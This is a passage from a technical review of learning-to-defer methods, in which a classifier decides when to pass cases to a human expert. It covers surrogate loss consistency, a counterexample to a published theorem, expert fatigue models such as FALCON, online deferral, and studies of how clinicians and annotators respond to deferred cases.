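When the expert is wrong, only the true label is a correct action. When the expert is right, deferring is correct too. Mao, Mohri and Zhong replace the error count in the first case with Ψ(q_Y) and in the second with Ψ(q_Y + q_defer), where Ψ is a decreasing function that reaches zero at 1. Each choice of Ψ gives a different loss. Ψ(t) = −log t gives the RealizableSurrogate without its factor of 2, Ψ(t) = 1−t gives a version of mean absolute error, and other choices give losses between these two. All are realizable-consistent for models closed under scaling.

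Under their theorem for the logarithmic version, the excess deferral loss is at most the square root of twice the excess surrogate loss. One step of the proof is the claim that, when a model gives its highest label score to a label other than the most likely one, swapping the scores of those two labels cannot raise the average loss.

This step fails in some cases. Suppose an X-ray belongs to the first class with probability 0.55 and to the second with probability 0.45, and the radiologist always answers "first class". Shares of 0.275 for the first class, 0.45 for the second and 0.275 for deferral give an average loss of

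−0.55·log(0.275 + 0.275) − 0.45·log 0.45 ≈ 0.688

which is the lowest possible. But the second class has the highest share, so the system is wrong 55% of the time, when it could be wrong only 45% of the time. Swapping the two labels' scores raises the loss to 0.758. The loss determines only the total share for the first class and deferral, and splitting that total evenly leaves each of them below the second class.

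The theorem is therefore false for the logarithmic loss, and RealizableSurrogate is not Bayes-consistent. The example meets the theorem's assumption that the expert always gives the same answer to the same input. If the expert's answers vary, the minimum can be unique and still give the wrong decision. The next table shows the ideal shares for the X-ray with class probabilities (0.7, 0.3), when the radiologist is equally accurate on both classes.

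| Radiologist's accuracy | First class | Second class | Defer | System's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.17 | Keep | Keep |
| 72% | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.38 | Keep | Defer |
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.53 | Defer | Defer |

The system wrongly keeps this image whenever the radiologist's accuracy is between 70% and 75%. This lowers accuracy on such images by at most five percentage points, but more data would not correct the error.

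The version with Ψ(t) = 1−t does have both kinds of consistency. With η_k(x) for the probability of label k and α(x) for the expert's chance of being right, its average loss is

1 − Σ η_k(x)·q_k − α(x)·q_defer

The loss is lowest when the action most likely to be right has the whole share. The action the system chooses always has a share of at least 1/(K+1), so the excess deferral loss is at most K+1 times the excess surrogate loss. With ten classes, a surrogate loss within 0.009 of its minimum guarantees a team error within 0.1 of the best possible. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved this bound for any deferral cost between 0 and 1, so it still holds when deferring carries a fee in that range.

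A loss with both guarantees therefore exists, which answers the broader question Mozannar and colleagues left open. It is the mixture loss with both parts measured as expected errors instead of log losses. Like other losses based on mean absolute error, it is hard to optimise.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared two members of their family with four other losses on COMPAS, hate speech and CIFAR-10H. One of the two had the highest average accuracy on each dataset, but the leads were at most 0.16 points and smaller than the variation between the three runs. Coverage differed more clearly on CIFAR-10H, where systems trained with the two losses classified about 77% of the images themselves, compared with 64% to 68% for the other four. Accuracy was similar, so the new systems needed fewer human answers. The other datasets did not show this advantage.

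### Several experts

Mao and colleagues extended the family to several experts in 2025. If V experts are right on a case, the loss becomes

(1−V)·Ψ(q_Y) + Σ Ψ(q_Y + q_j)

where the sum covers the experts who are right and q_j is the share for deferring to expert j. When two or more are right, the first weight is negative, which rules out the logarithm. With two correct experts, the model can split its shares between them and reduce q_Y towards zero, and the loss then falls without limit.

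With Ψ(t) = 1−t, the formula simplifies to one minus the total share of the correct actions. This version is realizable-consistent and Bayes-consistent for any number of experts. Unlike the extra-class loss, it doesn't depend on how the shares are divided among the correct experts.

On artificial data with a perfect linear solution and two experts, this loss came close to 100% accuracy, while two Bayes-consistent losses without the other guarantee did not. On four image datasets with simulated specialists, it was 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points more accurate than the better of those two losses, but models trained with it often deferred far more. On SVHN, the photographed house numbers, the model trained with this loss classified 27% of the images itself, compared with 65% and 79% for the other two. These tests had no penalty for consulting an expert, so the results don't show whether the gain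 in accuracy would justify one.

The two-stage loss is harder to extend. When there are more than two options, including the already trained classifier, Mao and colleagues prove realizable consistency only under the assumption that at most one option is right on each case. Real experts who agree on easy cases would violate that assumption.

### Training every model together

Liu and colleagues describe the 2025 results as the most general consistency analysis of learning to defer that they know of. They study systems in which every model can be trained, such as a set of classifiers built on language models of different sizes. A router, acting as the rejector, chooses which classifier answers, and larger models cost more to run.

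They weight each classifier's loss by the router's probability of choosing it, as the mixture loss does, but use a hinge loss instead of the log loss. With K classes, a classifier's lowest possible average hinge loss is K/(K−1) times its lowest possible error rate, so they multiply the running costs by the same factor. With two classes, for example, lowest error rates of 0.3 and 0.4 become losses of 0.6 and 0.8. The router therefore compares the classifiers correctly, which avoids the mismatch that made the mixture loss defer too often.

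Liu and colleagues proved that the loss is Bayes-consistent for any number of classifiers. If the router chooses among T classifiers at once, with K classes to predict, errors plus running costs exceed their minimum by at most T(K−1) times the excess surrogate loss. In a cascade, which tries the cheapest classifier first and decides at each step whether to continue, the multiplier is 2^(T−1)·(K−1), and they showed that it cannot be smaller in general. With three classifiers and ten classes, the multipliers are 27 and 36. They did not prove realizable consistency, which Pugnana and colleagues had established in 2025 for two classifiers trained together. They also note that the hinge loss can be harder to optimise than a logarithmic version.

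## Experts who tire or change: when the human is not a fixed part of the loss

Every loss so far treats α(x), the expert's accuracy on a given kind of case, as a fixed number. But people tire, lose concentration and improve with practice. Suppose a radiologist is right about 90% of the first 50 images they read in a day and 70% of the rest, while the classifier is right about 80% throughout. A rejector trained on the radiologist's early answers compares 90% with 80% and defers everything. On a day with 100 images, the team then gets 45 + 35 = 80 right, the same as the classifier alone. Deferring 50 images and keeping 50 would get 45 + 40 = 85 right. A rejector trained on whole days wouldn't find this split either, because the radiologist's daily average is also 80%.

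It also matters which 50 images the radiologist reads. Suppose the classifier is right on 88% of the 50 morning images and 72% of the 50 afternoon ones, so its average is still 80%. The best rule for a fixed expert decides each case separately. Even given the radiologist's exact current accuracy, it would defer every morning image, because 90% beats 88%. By the afternoon the radiologist is down to 70%, so the classifier keeps the rest, and the team gets 45 + 36 = 81 right. A system that left the morning images to the classifier and saved the radiologist for the afternoon would get 44 + 45 = 89 right. Each morning deferral adds an average of 0.02 correct answers but uses up a fresh reading that would have added 0.18 in the afternoon.

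### Counting the expert's workload

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built this dependence into the problem. Their method, FALCON, counts the cases the expert has taken in a session. Write ρ for that count. Deferring a case adds 1 to ρ, and keeping it leaves ρ unchanged. The simulated expert's accuracy first rises and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

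w(ρ) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start)·(ρ/a)² while ρ is at most a

w(ρ) = w_floor + (w_peak − w_floor) / (1 + e^(k(ρ−b))) after that

Here a is the workload at which the expert peaks, b is the midpoint of the decline, and k controls its steepness. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, the expert starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 10 cases, and falls to 85% after 75 and to 72% after 100.

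The rejector now takes ρ as an input along with x. The objective is to maximise the number of correct answers over the whole session while keeping the number of deferrals between a lower and an upper limit. This is a constrained Markov decision process, a sequence of choices in which each choice can change the situation for the next, with a limit on a running total. The earlier surrogate losses score each case separately, so they can't account for the benefit of saving the expert for later cases.

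FALCON uses reinforcement learning instead. It runs the rejector through many simulated sessions and makes a decision more likely if the rest of the session went better than expected. If the rejector defers too often, a penalty on deferring grows until the rate is back within set limits, and a second penalty does the same for deferring too rarely. To get a coverage of about 40%, Zhang and colleagues set the limits on the deferral rate at 55% and 65% of cases. They trained the classifier beforehand with ordinary cross-entropy and left it fixed, so FALCON is staged training with a rejector trained to account for later cases in the session.

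The benchmark uses four image datasets and draws a new fatigue curve for every session. On CIFAR-100, the simulated expert's accuracy starts at 70–90%, peaks at 80–100% and declines towards 40–50%, while the classifier's is about 65%. At any given workload, the expert is equally accurate on every image, so a system can gain only by choosing when to defer and by leaving the classifier the images it is likely to get right.

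The table gives team accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage, from 0% to 100%. The four rival methods include the extra-class loss.

| Dataset | FALCON | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| MiceBone (microscope images) | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| Flickr10K (emotions in photographs) | 64.4% | 63.3% |
| Chaoyang (colon tissue) | 84.1% | 83.2% |

Zhang and colleagues also trained and tested every method on three fatigue patterns. FALCON led the best rival by 0.8 points when the expert's accuracy stayed above 80%, by 3.8 with normal fatigue, and by 5.0 when the expert's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps. The larger lead under faster fatigue fits the worked example, where looking ahead helps only because a deferral now makes later ones less valuable. Memory alone didn't produce the gain. When the team added the same memory layers to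 the extra-class method without the reinforcement learning, accuracy rose at high coverage but fell at low coverage.

The rejector's input includes how many cases the expert has taken but not how many the expert got right, so it can't distinguish a radiologist who tires after 40 images from one who tires after 120. The method also assumes that obvious and difficult images are equally tiring and that the expert never recovers within a session. In one test, Zhang and colleagues used a published curve in which radiologists' correct recall rate on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again came first, but the expert's answers were still simulated.

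### Accuracy that follows the clock

Mou and colleagues assumed instead that the expert's accuracy depends on a case's position t in the sequence, regardless of who decides the earlier cases. Deferring a case then doesn't affect the expert's accuracy on later cases, so the one-case-at-a-time rule is optimal again, with the expert's accuracy at time t replacing the fixed α(x).

If the radiologist in the example drops to 70% accuracy at noon however many images they have read, giving them fewer images before noon won't keep them accurate afterwards, and the team can get at most 81 answers right. The best policy therefore depends on whether fatigue comes from the hour or the workload, even when the accuracy curves look the same.

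Tracking an expert's accuracy over time helps only if it crosses the classifier's accuracy. A radiologist whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85% over a day is still more accurate throughout than a classifier that is right 80% of the time.

Mou and colleagues adapted the extra-class loss in two ways. One version has a separate deferral output for each time step. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next and also receives the expert's result on the last deferred case. They proved that the first version is Bayes-consistent, and that the second is too if the network can represent the true probabilities. Unlike FALCON, both versions train the classifier and the rejector together.

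To get realistic curves, Mou and colleagues used CIFAR10H, which records the order in which each annotator labelled 200 images. Only 18 of the 2,571 annotators lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves. They based their simulated experts on three of these 18. The table gives team accuracy.

| Annotator's pattern | Ordinary extra-class loss | Recurrent version | Recurrent version, no feedback |
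|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp decline late in the session | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| Gradual changes | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

In the last column, the network received no feedback during testing on whether the expert was right, yet it performed almost as well. Most of the gain therefore came from learning in advance when this annotator's accuracy drops, and little came from detecting the drop as it happened. When the researchers added an unexpected 15-point drop lasting five images, the recurrent version's lead over the ordinary loss during those images shrank from 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points to 2.4, 0.7 and 0.15. Feedback accounted for 0.2 to 0.6 points of the remaining lead.

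They also replaced the simulated answers with the annotators' real ones. The recurrent version gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last gain was within the margin of error. But the training curves came from the same 200 answers that were replayed in the test. The system had in effect learned that the second annotator would lapse after about 100 images, which nobody could know before a new session.

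For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the shape of the curve from a study of 117,402 reports by radiology residents, whose preliminary reports diverged more from the final versions as the day went on. When they scaled the curve to the accuracy range of individual radiologists, the drift was too small to change the deferral decision over the week, so they magnified the swings within each day by a further factor of three or six, which they call a stress test. On the magnified curves, the average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.79 to 0.84 in one group and from 0.77 to 0.81 in the other.

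A fixed α(x) may therefore be good enough for radiologists who vary as little as the unmagnified curve suggests, but some vary more. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

### Learning while the experts come and go

A system that stops deferring to a tired expert also stops finding out whether the expert has recovered. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns under this restriction. Each case arrives with a list of the experts on duty. The system picks a label or one of those experts, then learns only whether that choice was right and what it cost. The system doesn't need a set of expert answers collected beforehand.

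To keep learning about the options it doesn't favour, the system sometimes picks at random. The chance of a random pick is one half for the first eight cases and then t^(−1/3) at case t, which is a tenth by the 1,000th case. At that point, with three labels and one expert, each option the system doesn't favour comes up 2.5% of the time. The update gives each such observation 40 times the ordinary weight, which makes the estimates right on average but noisy. Random picks would be hard to accept in a hospital, because three quarters of them would be arbitrary diagnoses.

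Dang and colleagues measure regret, the system's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. They prove that expected regret over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the bound on average excess loss per case shrinks like T^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many cases. The proof covers linear models and assumes that one fixed linear rule reaches the lowest possible surrogate loss on every case. This is a strong assumption, as the earlier examples with linear models show. The experts may change, but the input must include whatever a fixed rule would need to follow the change, such as the time.

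A second theorem improves the rate to √T, but under a condition that excludes useful experts. The condition gives each label a score equal to its probability and each expert a score of one minus their expected cost, and one option must hold at least 1−1/√T of the total score on every case. The labels' scores add up to 1 and no expert's score exceeds 1, so an expert can never hold more than half. The theorem starts at T = 16, where the required share is already three quarters, so the condition can hold only if one label is likely enough on every case that deferring never helps. With 10,000 cases, every expert's score would have to be about 0.01 or less. Dang and colleagues present the condition as theoretical and don't claim that their experiments meet it.

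In the main experiment, the system sorted 100,000 news stories into four topics with three simulated experts. Each expert knew two topics and guessed on the others, but the topics they knew and their availability changed over time. The experts the system consulted were usually right, and team accuracy rose while the experts' knowledge was changing. The system used a different update rule from the one in the proofs.

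### What people do with the cases a model passes on

Recorded labels usually come from people who saw all kinds of cases and worked without a model. In deployment, the expert sees only the cases that the model passes on, and usually knows why. The deferral loss assumes that the expert's answers would be the same in both settings.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), by Bondi and colleagues, tested this assumption with people judging real conservation data, varying what they were told about the model's decision to defer. People were significantly more accurate when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction. In that setting, recorded labels would have understated the expert's accuracy.

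A later trial found a less welcome effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these. Each clinician handled three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw every prediction, while the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some predictions.

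The model was trained beforehand and stayed fixed. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, which made the selection more accurate than any real rejector could achieve. They hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones, which made up about 11% of those hidden. They then compared treatment decisions on the conditions for which the model was wrong or withheld its prediction. Clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the wrong predictions. Withholding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians left significantly more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did without AI. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice. Because the cases without AI always came first, the order could explain some of the difference.

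Even a small change of this kind can make a rejector defer the wrong cases. Suppose clinicians' recorded answers are 62% accurate, but their accuracy falls to 58% when they are told that the system has deferred. A rejector trained on the records would defer cases that the classifier gets right 60% of the time, lowering expected accuracy on those cases by two percentage points. The deferral loss also counts unnecessary and missed treatments equally, so it would not change if missed treatments replaced the same number of unnecessary ones. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missed treatment may do more harm in this illness.

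The mix of deferred cases can affect people too. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) first measured how lopsided that mix becomes. In its chest X-ray data, 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. Systems that deferred 10% of all images deferred 38% to 48% of the images with that condition. If new patients have it at the same rate, it would appear in roughly 12% to 16% of the images the radiologist receives. In a separate test, making one class of galaxy rare in the training data raised its share of the deferred images from 51% to 90% with the RealizableSurrogate loss, which trains classifier and rejector jointly, and from 46% to 67% with the confidence comparison.

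They then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxies each as smooth or not smooth, using images that the jointly trained system had deferred. Some people saw an even mix and others saw mostly one class. Those with a very uneven mix were less accurate on the more common class, whichever class that was. Based on an exploratory analysis, Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt their own judgement after a long run of the same answer, as students do in multiple-choice tests.

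The researchers removed unclear images and set the proportions themselves, so the study isolates the effect of the mix but doesn't measure how a working team would perform. They also cite a more encouraging 2023 study by Hemmer and colleagues, which found that people felt more capable and more satisfied with cases a model had deferred than with randomly chosen ones. Neither the clinician trial nor the galaxy study compared joint with staged training, so they don't show whether the gains from joint training would persist with live experts.

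Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, changed the loss itself. Write s for what the system shows the person along with the case, such as a confidence score or a warning, and M_s for the answer that the person then gives. If the person's answer is final, the loss counts errors and each consultation costs c, their objective becomes

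E[ 1{h(X)≠Y}·1{r=0} + (1{M_s≠Y} + c)·1{r=1} ]

The system now chooses s as well as r, while the classifier stays fixed. Gao and colleagues learn a model that predicts the outcome of each combination of choices, then favour the combinations with the lowest predicted loss. If the fee changes, the system can recalculate its choices without retraining. But the training data must include enough examples of people responding to each kind of display, and labels collected without a model can't provide those examples.

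They tested the method on a simulator fitted to real human responses, on recorded interactions between radiologists and AI, and on house-price prediction. It matched or outperformed the methods they compared it with. In this loss, the person's answer depends on the current case and what the system shows with it, but not on earlier cases. The loss can therefore represent the effect that Bondi and colleagues found, but not fatigue or the doubt that may follow a long run of similar galaxies.
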